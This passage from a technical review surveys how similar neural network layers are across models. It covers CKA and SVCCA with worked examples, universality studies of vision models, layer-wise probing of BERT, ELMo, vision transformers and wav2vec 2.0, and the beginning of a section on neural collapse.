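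*SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) avoids the problem of mixtures by comparing whole layers instead. For each layer, the method keeps the directions along which the representations vary most, enough of them to cover 99 per cent of the variance. It then finds a weighted sum of the first layer's directions and a weighted sum of the second layer's that correlate as strongly as possible. It repeats this for further pairs of sums, each uncorrelated with the previous ones, and averages the correlations. The colour neurons in the example would get a perfect score, because each pair is a mixture of the other.

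In the best-known finding from SVCCA, Raghu and colleagues compared each layer of a single network during training with its own final state and found that layers near the input settled first. They suggested saving computation by freezing layers progressively, starting at the input. Zeiler and Fergus had seen the same order in their pictures of feature maps. But a layer that settles early may settle into a form that no other network shares, so this finding is not evidence that representations recur across networks.

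*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) introduced CKA, a measure for comparing networks, and tested it on networks with the same design but different random starting weights. Each layer of one network should be most similar to the layer at the same depth in the other. According to *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2020), CKA reliably identified the corresponding layers, while several older measures did not.

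Kornblith and colleagues also compared networks trained on CIFAR-10 with networks trained on CIFAR-100, and found that the early layers were similar but the later layers were not. Of these early results, this one comes closest to showing the general-to-specific pattern, because the networks had different classes to learn. How much it supports the pattern depends on what a low CKA score means.

### What a low CKA score means

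Suppose a researcher runs $n$ inputs through two layers and shifts every feature so that its average over the inputs is zero. Let $K_{ij}$ be the dot product of the first layer's representations of inputs $i$ and $j$, which is large when the layer represents the two inputs as similar. Let $L_{ij}$ be the same for the second layer. Linear CKA is then

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij} L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} L_{ij}^2}}.$$

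The score is 1 when the two tables of similarities are the same up to a constant factor. Reordering the neurons, rotating the whole representation, or multiplying every feature by the same number doesn't change the score, but multiplying only one feature does. In a small example of this, layer X has one feature and layer Y has two, the first identical to X's.

| Input | Layer X | Layer Y | Layer Y with its second feature tripled |
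|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | (1, 1) | (1, 3) |
| 2 | 1 | (1, −1) | (1, −3) |
| 3 | −1 | (−1, 1) | (−1, 3) |
| 4 | −1 | (−1, −1) | (−1, −3) |

For X and the original Y, the sum in the numerator is 16, the squares of $K$ add up to 16 and those of $L$ to 32, so

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{16}{\sqrt{16}\,\sqrt{32}} \approx 0.71.$$

Tripling Y's second feature leaves the numerator at 16 but raises the sum of the squares of $L$ to 1,312, so

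$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{16}{\sqrt{16}\,\sqrt{1312}} \approx 0.11.$$

Layer Y still contains X exactly, so a linear probe could read X's feature from it without error. The score fell because Y now places input 1 nearer to input 3 than to input 2, whereas X represents inputs 1 and 2 identically. A low CKA score therefore shows that the inputs vary most along different directions in the two layers, not that either layer lacks what the other contains. The later layers of the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks may have shared many features but weighted them differently.

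SVCCA is less sensitive to this, and gives a score of 1 for both versions of Y. But multiplying the second feature by 10 makes it account for just over 99 per cent of Y's variance, so SVCCA's first step discards the feature that Y shares with X, and the score drops to 0.

A high CKA score can also mislead, because when a single direction carries nearly all the variance in each layer, the score depends almost entirely on whether those two directions agree. Hundreds of smaller features hardly affect it. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* reports that similarity between networks tends to grow with their size and performance, even between vision and language models, but warns that this apparent convergence depends crucially on the measure.

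### Blocks of layers that no other network shares

Nguyen and colleagues used CKA to compare ResNets of many widths and depths, mainly on CIFAR-10. In small networks, every layer had a counterpart in a second network trained from different random weights. The similarity map between two such networks looked much like the map of one network compared with itself. When two networks had different designs, layers at about the same relative depth corresponded.

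Nguyen and colleagues found that wide or deep networks had a long run of layers, mostly in the later part of the network, with almost identical representations. They called this the block structure. When they compared two large networks of the same design, layers outside the block were still somewhat similar across the two networks, but layers inside the block were very different.

The block appeared when a network was large relative to the amount of training data. Nguyen and colleagues could produce it in narrower networks by training them on fewer images. Within a block, one direction accounted for most of the variance, and each layer passed it on to the next. When the researchers removed this direction, the block almost disappeared from the similarity map. The low scores between networks therefore mainly reflect differences in the networks' dominant directions. As in the example with layers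 X and Y, the networks may still share many smaller features.

The networks had all learned the same task, so task specificity cannot explain why their blocks differ, even though the differences seem to support the view that late layers are not universal. The layers inside a block also contributed little to the task. Linear probe accuracy barely improved from one layer to the next, and Nguyen and colleagues could delete several of these layers from the middle stage of the network with little effect on accuracy. These late layers are specific to one training run because the network had more capacity than the task required.

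A theoretical result suggests that networks without spare capacity should agree more closely. In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) study pairs of networks that solve a hard task with as few neurons as possible. They measure a task's difficulty for a layer by the smallest number of neurons whose nonlinear step the task requires.

Their first theorem is that if two networks' representations match, up to a linear conversion, at one layer and at the next, then the individual neurons that the task requires must match as well. If a layer has 100 neurons and the task requires at least 80, then at least 80 of them have a counterpart in the other network that is identical except for scale. Their second theorem is that if two such networks match linearly at the last layer, they also match at every earlier layer.

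This gives a reason to expect early layers to recur across networks more than late ones. By the theorem, networks that agree at the end also agree at the beginning, but it leaves open whether the converse holds. The exact versions assume a perfect match, which real networks never reach, so Yamins and Nayebi add approximate versions. The assumption that networks have no neurons to spare is harder to meet. The large ResNets clearly violated it, and their late layers also differed most.

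### Comparing weights instead of representations

Two layers can produce similar representations with different weights, so Guth and Ménard (2024), in *On the Universality of Neural Encodings in CNNs*, compared the weights directly. They first extracted the main patterns from the spatial filters in each layer of VGG networks. They found nearly the same patterns at every depth from the second layer onwards, whether they trained the network on ImageNet, CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. The patterns appeared even when they assigned the training labels at random. This agrees with the later finding by Babaiee and colleagues that eight filters can replace nearly all those in a ConvNeXt.

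Guth and Ménard then fixed the spatial filters to this common set and trained only the channel-mixing weights. The ConvNeXt experiments did not establish whether these weights are general or specific. The weights are also harder to compare, because each network arranges and mixes the previous layer's outputs differently.

To solve this, Guth and Ménard found the rotation $A$ that brings the first network's representation $\phi(x)$ as close as possible to the second network's $\phi'(x)$. If $\phi'(x) \approx A\phi(x)$, then a neuron with weights $w$ in the first network computes nearly the same output as one with weights $w' \approx Aw$ in the second. After applying the rotation, they compared the distribution of weights in each layer, without pairing individual neurons.

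After this correction, the channel-mixing weights of networks trained on different collections of photographs were similar "well beyond the first few layers", though less so than the spatial filters. This counts against a sharp change from general to dataset-specific features near the input. Guth and Ménard also believe that this similarity explains why transfer learning works. Shared weights would help with transfer, but their comparison only measures whether similar weights recur across separately trained networks. It also covers only natural images and one family of plain convolutional networks, so it can't show how far the similarity would extend to a network trained on medical scans.

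### 162 vision models at four depths

In May 2026, *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* extended the comparison to 162 models, including 99 convolutional networks and 51 transformers. Some had learned to classify images, others to match images with captions, and others had learned without labels. Because CKA gives only one number for a whole layer, the researchers broke each layer into parts that they could match and inspect separately:

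1. They ran 22,248 photographs of objects through each model, 12 for each of 1,854 categories, and recorded the representations at one depth.
2. They computed how similar the model's representations were for every pair of photographs, on a scale from 0 to 1.
3. They summarised this table of similarities with 50 dimensions. Each dimension gives every photograph a score of zero or more. One might give high scores to food, for example, and low scores to everything else.
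4. For every pair of models, they matched the 50 dimensions one to one so that the total agreement was as high as possible.
5. They corrected for the agreement expected by chance, which they estimated by shuffling the photographs, and averaged each dimension's result over the other 161 models.

In symbols, step 3 looks for a table $W$ of non-negative scores such that $WW^\top$ comes as close as possible to the table of similarities. Agreement in step 4 is the squared cosine between two columns of scores,

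$$s(w, v) = \frac{(w^\top v)^2}{\lVert w \rVert^2\, \lVert v \rVert^2},$$

which is 1 when two dimensions rank and space the photographs identically. The final average is the dimension's universality. A value near 1 means that almost every other model has the same dimension, and a value near 0 means that the match is no better than chance.

The main analysis used the layer just before the output. The researchers then repeated it at three earlier depths. They also asked volunteers recruited online whether the 64 photographs with the highest scores on a dimension shared a meaning (such as "all vehicles"), a visual property (such as colour), both, or neither.

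| Relative depth | Mean universality | Correlation between universality and semantic content |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.377 | 0.26 |
| 50% | 0.349 | 0.31 |
| 90% | 0.243 | 0.48 |
| Penultimate layer | 0.196 | 0.61 |

Average universality fell with depth, as the general-to-specific pattern predicts, with most of the decline in the second half of the network. However, even early layers were far from identical across models, and late layers still had much more in common than expected by chance. Random noise scored 0.030 under the same procedure.

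The decline is less certain than it looks in the table. The researchers point out that they scored each depth against its own set of layers, so the four averages are not on a common scale. The procedure also adds some disagreement. When they ran it repeatedly on the penultimate layer of a single model, the dimensions from different runs had a median agreement of 0.84, not 1. If the procedure finds the same 50 dimensions more reliably in early layers, those layers would score higher without being any more alike across networks.

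A bigger problem is that untrained networks also share some structure. When the researchers compared the penultimate layers of untrained networks with each other, average universality was 0.223, slightly higher than the 0.196 for trained networks, although the two figures again come from different sets. Scored against the trained networks, the untrained ones reached only 0.047. But the researchers ran this control only on the penultimate layer, so the properties of the photographs and architectures might account for a good part of the 0.377 in early layers.

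Volunteers rated 3 per cent of the early-layer dimensions as purely semantic and another 14 per cent as a mixture of semantic and visual. In the penultimate layer, 80 per cent of the dimensions in the most universal group were semantic or mixed. In the least universal group, volunteers saw nothing in common among the photographs for 78 per cent of the dimensions. A dimension for prepared food had a universality of 0.30, one for round objects such as dials and wheels had 0.15, and one whose photographs seemed unrelated had 0.01.

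Late layers share fewer features on average than early layers, but the features they share mostly represent kinds of object. This does not fit the common view that universal features are edges and colours and that anything more abstract is specific to a task. The result depends partly on the photographs, most of which show a single everyday object, and on the models, many of which were trained to recognise such objects. Repeating the analysis with photographs of cluttered scenes gave a similar ranking of the models, but those photographs also showed objects.

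Some of the comparisons also test whether late layers depend on the training task. The collection includes 25 ResNet-50 networks trained on the same images, each for a different task, such as estimating depth, removing noise or naming objects. When grouped by related tasks, these networks had average scores between 0.05 and 0.12, well below the median of 0.22 for all models. Of the 25, the networks trained to classify objects or scenes scored highest. By contrast, the researchers found no significant difference between convolutional networks, transformers and other designs among networks trained on ImageNet classification.

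This looks like task specificity in the penultimate layer, but universality depends on which other models are in the collection. The 162 models include dozens of object classifiers but few networks trained to estimate depth. If most were depth estimators, the ranking might be reversed. The researchers conclude that no single choice of architecture, training objective or data explains universality, since several other comparisons between objectives showed no significant difference.

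They also measured how much each dimension contributes to its own model by removing it and checking how much worse the remaining dimensions reproduce the similarities. Shared dimensions contributed no more than unique ones. A whole-layer measure such as CKA therefore combines shared and unique dimensions, so two models can share a number of dimensions and still get a modest score.

### Shared dimensions at every depth

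In an earlier study, *Universal Dimensions of Visual Representation*, Chen and Bonner (2024) found much less change with depth. They took layers from the full depth of each network, except the final classification layer, and split each layer into its principal components, the uncorrelated directions along which its representations vary. They then predicted each component from the activations of every other network, using a weighted sum. A component's universality is the average correlation between these predictions and its true values.

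The comparison covered three groups of trained networks. The first contained 20 copies of ResNet-18 that differed only in their random starting weights. The second contained 19 architectures trained on ImageNet classification. The third contained nine networks that all used the ResNet-50 design but were trained on different tasks, including classifying objects, recognising how far an image had been rotated and solving jigsaw puzzles made from images.

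The three groups gave similar results. Most of the more than 200,000 components had universality scores near zero, but a small number came close to 1. Chen and Bonner found these highly universal components at all depths, including the deepest layers they tested, and not only in the early layers, as they had considered possible. The distribution of scores changed little from layer to layer. The group trained on different tasks matters most for the general-to-specific pattern, because even these networks shared highly universal components in their late layers.

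The two studies measure different things, which could explain part of the disagreement. Chen and Bonner count a component as shared if the other network contains the information anywhere in its activations. By this measure, layer X in the earlier example is fully present in layer Y, no matter how large Y's second feature becomes. The 2026 study requires a single matching dimension. But Chen and Bonner got much the same pattern when they required one-to-one matches, so this can't be the whole explanation.

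Chen and Bonner also emphasise the most universal components, while the 2026 study reports averages. The two results are compatible, since a few features could recur in nearly every network at every depth even as the average falls. Both contradict the idea that late layers have nothing in common. Chen and Bonner also found some highly universal components in untrained networks, but those in trained networks resembled activity in the human visual cortex much more closely.

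### Do networks go through the same steps?

Two networks may reach similar representations through different steps. One could separate objects by shape and then by colour, and another could do the reverse. In *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations*, Mahaut and Baroni (2026) traced these steps in four large models. ConvNeXt and the transformer ViT had learned to classify images. DINOv2, another transformer, had learned without labels, and iGPT had learned to predict the next pixel.

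Their measure, called information imbalance, uses only nearest neighbours. For each image, they find its nearest neighbour in layer A and check how that neighbour ranks in layer B. With $N$ images,

$$\Delta(A \to B) \approx \frac{2}{N}\,\big\langle r^B \mid r^A = 1 \big\rangle,$$

where $r^A$ and $r^B$ are ranks by distance and the brackets stand for the average. If the nearest neighbour in A is always the nearest in B, the result is close to 0. If it could be anywhere in the ranking, the average rank is about $N/2$ and the result is about 1. The measure has a direction, unlike CKA, so it can reveal that one layer contains information that another lacks.

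Among three of the four models, layers at the same relative depth predicted each other best. The exception was iGPT, whose layers all had nearly the same structure and most resembled the early layers of the other models.

Late layers differed more. The last layers of DINOv2 predicted the neighbours in ViT and iGPT fairly well, but those models predicted DINOv2's last layers poorly. To look for the missing information, Mahaut and Baroni grouped images by edge density, colour warmth and texture, then counted how many of an image's ten nearest neighbours belonged to one of its groups. In the early layers of all four models the share was above 48 per cent, compared with about 15 per cent for random neighbours. It fell considerably in the late layers of ViT and ConvNeXt but stayed high in DINOv2 and iGPT.

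A test for meaning used photographs that several people had named. In ViT, ConvNeXt and DINOv2, images with the same names were closer neighbours in deeper layers. In iGPT this grouping was weak in every layer, though strongest in the middle ones.

These differences fit the models' training objectives. A classifier can discard the colour of the lawn once it has recognised the dog, whereas a model that predicts the next pixel still needs that colour in its last layers. The first part of the pattern holds reasonably well here, since all four models start with similar low-level groupings. The late layers also vary with the objective, but in iGPT the most semantic layers are in the middle. The four models also differ in size, data and architecture, so the comparison cannot prove that the objective caused the differences. DINOv2, for example, has more than three times as many weights as ViT, which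 may allow it to retain more information.

### The same features in different models

Some researchers ask a similar question about individual features. In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues proposed that networks consist of understandable features joined into circuits, groups of connected neurons that compute something together. They also proposed the universality hypothesis, that similar features and circuits form in different models and for different tasks.

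Olah and colleagues gave only a few examples of similar features recurring across separately trained networks, and they regarded this as the least certain of their three main claims. They found neurons that detect curves, and others that detect a boundary between fine and coarse texture, in AlexNet, VGG, ResNet and InceptionV1, an earlier relative of Inception v4. Both kinds of neuron detect fairly simple visual patterns, and they said it was still unclear whether such low-level features were the exception or the rule. They did not systematically compare early and late layers, so the examples support recurrence only in early layers, where almost everyone expected it.

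Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues (2023), in *Rosetta Neurons*, searched automatically for matching neurons across eight vision models, some of which recognise images and some of which generate them. A generative model produced pictures, and the researchers recorded where in each picture every neuron of every model was active. They kept a pair of neurons if their activity maps correlated strongly and each was among the other's best matches.

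Some of the matched neurons responded to parts of objects rather than to edges or colours. These matches are stronger evidence than a shared response to whole images, because the neurons also have to respond at the same places in the picture. The matches also span models with very different training objectives. But the search was designed to find matching neurons, so it doesn't establish what fraction of a typical late layer has a partner, or whether that fraction is smaller than in an early layer.

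Li and colleagues had already found that groups of neurons matched where individual ones did not, so single neurons may not be the right unit to compare. A sparse autoencoder instead rewrites a layer's representation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, in the hope that each direction stands for one concept. Researchers usually train one autoencoder per model and then have to match thousands of directions between dictionaries. In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues trained a single dictionary for three vision models at once. Their autoencoder takes the representation from one model and has to reconstruct those of all three, so training favors directions that the models share.

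The shared dictionary contained simple properties such as colours, as well as parts of objects and whole objects. Thasarathan and colleagues used only the final layer of each model, so they did not examine depth. Their result is still relevant to the claim that deep layers are task-specific, because the three models had learned from class labels, image captions and images alone. However, a method that rewards shared directions tends to find them, and even a good shared dictionary does not show how useful those directions would be for a new task.

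## The first layer-by-layer studies of transformers, 2018 to 2021

Attention can combine distant parts of the input from the first block, unlike the filters of a convolutional network. So if the early layers of a transformer still hold mostly local information, this is largely a result of training. The last layers may also hold information from the early layers, because the residual stream carries it forward.

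The training task usually differs as well. Most image networks of the 2010s learned from labels supplied by people, whereas language and speech models mostly learn to predict parts of their own input, such as a missing word. Their last layers have to help predict a word or a sound, and it isn't obvious how useful those layers are for other tasks.

### Grammar and meaning in BERT

In 2018, Peters and colleagues noticed that the lower layers of a language model encoded local grammar and the higher layers encoded more complex meaning. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) examined this in detail in BERT, a transformer from Google. BERT is trained to fill in hidden words using the words on both sides, and to judge whether one sentence follows another. The "pipeline" in the title is an older way of building language software in stages. One program labelled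 each word's part of speech, the next worked out the grammar, and later ones identified names, who did what to whom (semantic roles), and which expressions referred to the same thing (coreference).

Tenney and colleagues froze BERT's weights and trained probes for eight such tasks. Each probe received only the vectors of the words it had to label, so any information about the rest of the sentence had to come from BERT. They located each task in the 24-layer version of BERT in two ways:

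- They gave a probe a weighted sum of all layers and let training choose the weights $s_\ell$, which add up to 1. The average layer number under these weights, $\sum_\ell \ell\, s_\ell$, is the task's centre of gravity.
- They trained a series of probes, each with access to one more layer than the last, and recorded the gain in score $\Delta_\ell$ from adding layer $\ell$. The task's expected layer is the average layer number weighted by these gains:

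$$\bar{E}_\Delta = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{24} \ell\,\Delta_\ell}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{24} \Delta_\ell}.$$

If a probe's score rises by 20 points at layer 1, 10 at layer 2 and 10 at layer 10, the expected layer is $(20 + 20 + 100)/40 = 3.5$, although the score does not rise at layer 3 or layer 4.

The tasks appeared in the order of the old pipeline: part of speech, phrases, grammatical links between words, semantic roles, and then coreference. The 12-layer version showed the same general order at roughly the same relative depths. Grammatical information was concentrated in a few layers, while information about meaning was spread across nearly the whole network.

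However, the two measures gave very different depths for the tasks. For many tasks the largest gains came in layers 1 to 7, but the learned weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues explain that shallow cues are enough for most examples and only the hard ones need later layers. Their probes got 89 per cent of part-of-speech labels right from layer 0, before BERT uses any context.

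Individual sentences often departed from this order. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes first labelled "toronto" as a place and later as an organisation, which is correct because it refers to the sports team. According to Tenney and colleagues' conference poster, that label changed between layers 3 and 7, but by layer 2 or 3 the probes had already labelled "toronto" as the one being smoked. Information about the word's role, a later stage of the pipeline, seems to have helped to correct its entity type, an earlier stage.

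### Is it really a sequence of stages?

Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, reproduced these findings but rejected the interpretation, arguing that the tasks differ in how much text they involve. A name usually takes up a few neighbouring words, but a verb and its object can be ten words apart, and BERT may need more layers to connect distant words, whatever the task. They therefore sorted the examples by context length, the distance between the outermost words involved.

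Within every range of lengths, grammatical links had a lower expected layer than names. But when the researchers used only links spanning nine or more words and only names spanning three to five, names had the lower expected layer. By varying the mix of lengths, they could produce 196 of the 5,040 possible rankings of seven tasks. The order is therefore far from arbitrary, but it depends partly on which sentences are in the test data.

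Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, checked the published results statistically. The order of the pipeline had a correlation of 0.93 with the expected layer but only 0.32 with the centre of gravity, which could easily be chance with eight tasks. They also object to the expected layer because it treats layer numbers as quantities that can be averaged. For the three tasks most concerned with meaning, the gains were spread too widely for the average to identify a particular place in the network. For six of the eight tasks, the largest single gain came at layer 1.

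Niu and colleagues found a similar problem in a 2019 study by Jawahar and colleagues, which had reported that BERT captures surface information such as sentence length in its bottom layers, grammar in the middle and meaning at the top. Four of the five meaning tasks peaked between layers 6 and 9, the same range as all three grammar tasks. Only the surface tasks, as a group, peaked outside that range. The differences between layers were also small. For example, scores for recognising a sentence's tense differed by 0.3 points between layers 6 and 11.

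BERT's lower layers probably contain most of what a probe needs to detect simple properties of words, and harder or longer-range cases seem to benefit from more layers. The evidence for a separate grammar stage followed by a meaning stage is much weaker, but the idea has lasted. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) calls grammar followed by meaning the "emergent consensus" for large language models, and partially confirms it with different methods. *Where meaning lives* (2026) is more cautious, noting that most of the evidence comes from single models or a few properties and that the location of a property seems to depend strongly on the architecture.

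Even if BERT's layers formed a perfect pipeline, that would not show that the later ones are task-specific. BERT was never trained on coreference labels, so if coreference is easiest to recover from its later layers, those layers are useful for a task other than the ones it was trained on.

### Which layers of a language model transfer best

Liu, Gardner and colleagues (2019) studied transferability more directly in *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations*. They trained linear probes on every layer of six frozen language models, using seventeen tasks. Some of the models were LSTMs, recurrent networks that read a text one word at a time and carry a summary forward, and the others were transformers.

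Three versions of a model called ELMo differ only in architecture, so they can be compared fairly. All three learned to predict the next and previous words in about 800 million words of news. The table gives their accuracy, in per cent, at supertagging, or labelling each word with its detailed grammatical role. Layer 0 represents each word without context.

| ELMo version | Layer 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
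|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-layer LSTM | 73.4 | 93.3 | 91.2 | | | | |
| 4-layer LSTM | 73.4 | 93.8 | 92.5 | 91.6 | 90.7 | | |
| 6-layer transformer | 73.1 | 91.7 | 92.7 | 92.8 | 91.9 | 91.1 | 90.2 |

The LSTMs fit the general-to-specific pattern, with layer 1 best on most tasks and scores generally falling in later layers. In the transformers, the best layer varied with the task and was usually near the middle. The 24-layer BERT shows this across more layers. The scores below are out of 100, and the events score is a correlation multiplied by 100.

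| Task | Layer 0 | Best layer | Layer 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 89.8 | 96.7 (layers 13 and 14) | 92.6 |
| Supertagging | 71.1 | 94.3 (layer 16) | 87.7 |
| Recognising names | 54.0 | 84.4 (layer 17) | 74.8 |
| Finding the parts joined by words like "and" | 16.7 | 47.8 (layer 17) | 34.4 |
| Judging whether an event happened | 52.8 | 76.3 (layer 19) | 72.7 |
| Judging whether two expressions corefer | 73.8 | 81.1 (layer 21) | 79.4 |

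On all six tasks, the last layer was worse than the best layer but better than layer 0. Most of the loss in supertagging came in the last four layers, since layer 20 still scored 93.1. This looks like a long rise followed by a short drop near the output, rather than a steady loss of generality. But in OpenAI's 12-layer transformer, which reads only from left to right, the last layer was the best one for supertagging and recognizing names.

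To find out whether the drop comes from specialisation, Liu and colleagues tested how well each layer of the ELMo models supports the pretraining objective. They trained a new output layer on each one and measured its perplexity,

$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(w_i)\Big),$$

where $p(w_i)$ is the probability given to the correct word. If this probability is always one in twenty, perplexity is 20, so lower is better. In the LSTMs, higher layers generally had lower perplexity. In the transformer the top layer was also best, but the middle layers showed no steady trend. Across the models, layers that predicted words better tended to do worse on the probing tasks.

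Liu and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between information that helps predict the next word and other information, because both must fit in a vector of fixed length. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on three small models. Liu and colleagues could not run the test on BERT, whose training code was not public, so the drop in its last layers is consistent with the explanation but does not confirm it. They also suggest that higher layers contain information about meaning because it happens to help predict words. If so, a model trained on a different objective could have that information in other layers or lack it.

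The best layer for transfer also depended on the amount of training data. When Liu and colleagues trained the two-layer LSTM to predict words in the full 800 million words of text, layer 1 averaged 79.1 and layer 0 only 64.4. When they used a much smaller collection, the network learned little about context that was worth transferring, and layer 0 transferred best, with an average score of 66.5 compared with 65.9 for layer 1.

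### Vision transformers compared with ResNets

Researchers can use image models to separate the effect of the architecture from that of the objective. In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021) compared vision transformers with ResNets trained mostly on the same task, classifying the photographs in JFT-300M, a very large collection.

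"Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?" (Raghu et al., 2021) used centered kernel alignment (CKA) to measure the similarity between every pair of layers within a network. The ResNets divided into stages, with low similarity between early and late layers. In the vision transformers, similarity was high between almost all layers, even the earliest and latest.

In a direct comparison, the lower half of a ResNet resembled roughly the lowest quarter of a vision transformer, and the ResNet's upper half resembled about the next third. The last third of the transformer did not closely resemble any part of the ResNet.

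The residual stream explains the high similarity within a transformer better than the idea that its layers hardly do anything. Two layers have much of their running sum in common even if the blocks between them make important changes. Raghu and colleagues tested this by training transformers in which one block lacked the skip connections that carry this sum forward. The layers before that block no longer resembled the layers after it, and removing the connections from a middle block lowered performance by 4 per cent.

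They also measured how much of each vector came through the skip connection, using the ratio $\lVert z \rVert / \lVert f(z) \rVert$, where $z$ is the part carried past a layer and $f(z)$ is what the layer adds. This ratio was much higher in the vision transformer than in the ResNet. In the first half of the vision transformer, the layers added a lot to the image patch vectors but left the CLS token, which collects information for the final classification, mostly unchanged. In the second half, the pattern reversed.

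Even on the same task, what a transformer's last layer contains can depend on which vectors the output layer uses. When Raghu and colleagues trained a transformer to classify images from a CLS token, each patch's vector in the final block still resembled its own part of the input image more than other parts, and probes trained on single patches classified images poorly. When they removed the CLS token and averaged the patch vectors instead, the patches kept less information about their position, and a single patch classified images about as well as all of them together.

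### Local attention and the amount of data

The early layers of vision transformers can also show whether training leads to local features when the design doesn't require them. Each attention layer has several heads, and each head combines information from different image patches using its own weights. For each head, Raghu and colleagues averaged the pixel distance between a patch and the patches it drew on, counting patches with larger weights more. Some heads in the lowest layers worked locally and others across the whole image, while all heads in the highest layers worked across the whole image.

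The local heads also produced the features most like those of a convolutional network. When the researchers compared groups of heads from the first block with the lower layers of a ResNet, similarity fell steadily as the heads' average distance grew. A vision transformer's first layer therefore contains something like the usual convolutional features, along with others that a convolutional network cannot compute so early.

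The larger vision transformers learned to attend locally in their early layers only when they had enough training data. When Raghu and colleagues trained them on ImageNet alone, the early layers did not learn this, and the networks performed much worse. Local early features therefore help with photographs, but training on photographs doesn't always produce them.

Another result seems to contradict this. The researchers trained transformers on parts of JFT-300M and compared each layer with the same layer of a network trained on all of it. The lower layers were already very similar with a small part of the data, which the paper gives as 3 per cent in one place and 10 per cent in another. The higher layers needed much more data, especially in the larger model. But 3 per cent of roughly 300 million images is about 9 million, several times the size of ImageNet, so early layers may need less data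 than late ones but still more than ImageNet provides.

More data also made the later layers more useful for other tasks. Raghu and colleagues trained probes to recognise ImageNet's classes from ten examples per class. In the larger transformers, probes on the middle layers were up to about 30 percentage points more accurate when the model had been trained on JFT-300M rather than on ImageNet itself.

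### Speech layers that return towards the input

In speech models, the last layers can become more like the input again. *Layer-wise Analysis of a Self-supervised Speech Representation Model* (Pasad, Chou and Livescu, 2021) studied wav2vec 2.0, a 2020 model that learns from recordings without transcripts. Its convolutional layers turn the sound wave into a series of short frames, which pass through 12 or 24 transformer layers. During training, the model has to pick out the true content of a hidden stretch of speech from among wrong alternatives.

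Pasad and colleagues compared each transformer layer with the output of the convolutional layers, using a correlation method related to SVCCA. Similarity fell towards the middle of the network and then rose again, "as if reconstructing the input". This makes sense given the training objective, which requires the model's final output to match a piece of its own input.

The return was not complete, as at least one of the last two layers usually broke the trend. The exception disappeared when Pasad and colleagues hid parts of the recording, as in training, and looked only at those parts. The last two layers therefore seem adapted to filling in hidden parts, though the researchers could not explain exactly how.

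They also traced what each layer contained in a 24-layer version trained on 60,000 hours of speech. The last convolutional layers and first transformer layers resembled the standard sound features that engineers use. Information about individual speech sounds was strongest at layer 11 and again at layers 18 and 19. Word identity was strongest between layers 12 and 18, and word meaning, measured by similarity to word vectors learned from text, between layers 14 and 16. In this model, the most abstract content was in the middle layers, and information about speech sounds peaked again after it.

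The order was less clear in the 12-layer version, where scores for speech sounds peaked at layers 6 and 7 and scores for meaning at layers 7 and 8. All these measurements used vectors from short stretches of speech, so a layer's score falls if it moves information about a word to another part of the recording, even though the information still exists.

When Pasad and colleagues fine-tuned the model to transcribe speech, the late layers moved away from the input instead of back towards it. They also changed more than the other layers and became better at identifying words. This suggested that their original weights might be a poor starting point, so the researchers reset the last three of 12 layers to random weights before fine-tuning on ten minutes of transcribed speech. The share of words the model got wrong fell from 49.0 to 44.1 per cent on the clearer test recordings. With one or ten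 hours of speech, resetting only the last layer worked best, and the improvement was half a percentage point or less.

In 2014, Yosinski and colleagues had found the opposite in image networks, where copied late layers were a better starting point than random ones. One likely reason is that both of their tasks were to name objects in photographs, while identifying a hidden stretch of sound and transcribing speech require different outputs. The 2022 review *Self-Supervised Speech Representation Learning* notes that text transformers trained to fill in hidden words also compress their input and then reconstruct it.

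Models of text, images and speech thus all tend to move from local to more abstract or wide-ranging content, at least through the first half of the network. The content of the late layers depends on the pretraining objective, so a model's most abstract layer may not be its last. *Comparative layer-wise analysis of self-supervised speech models* (2022) extended the work on wav2vec 2.0 to 11 models and found that information about sounds and words peaked in different layers in different models. Models with similar pretraining objectives showed similar trends across layers, even when their training data differed. For several tasks, a single frozen middle layer worked as well as or better than all the layers combined.

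## Late layers that discard information other tasks need, 2020 to 2026

A late layer can become specific to its task by discarding information, without learning any features that are useless for other tasks. For example, an image classifier trained to recognise cars can discard a car's colour and make without becoming less accurate, but its last layers are then less useful for telling a Volvo from a Fiat. From 2020 onwards, researchers measured how much information classifiers discard, at which layer the loss starts and which training choices make it worse.

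### Neural collapse

The loss is most extreme when training continues after the network already classifies every training image correctly. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied this period. The network makes no more errors on the training images, but training can still lower the loss, the number it tries to reduce, by making the correct answers more confident. Papyan and colleagues trained 480 networks of three convolutional designs on seven image collections, from handwritten digits to ImageNet, and examined the representation just before the output layer. They found four changes, which they named neural collapse:

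1. The representations of all training images of a class shrink towards a single point, the class average.
2. The class averages move to equal distances from their common centre and spread out at equal angles, as far apart as possible.
3. The output layer's weights for each class come to point in the same direction as that class's average.
4. The network simply picks the class whose average is nearest.

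With $C$ classes, the cosine of the angle between any two class averages, seen from the centre, approaches

$$-\frac{1}{C-1}.$$

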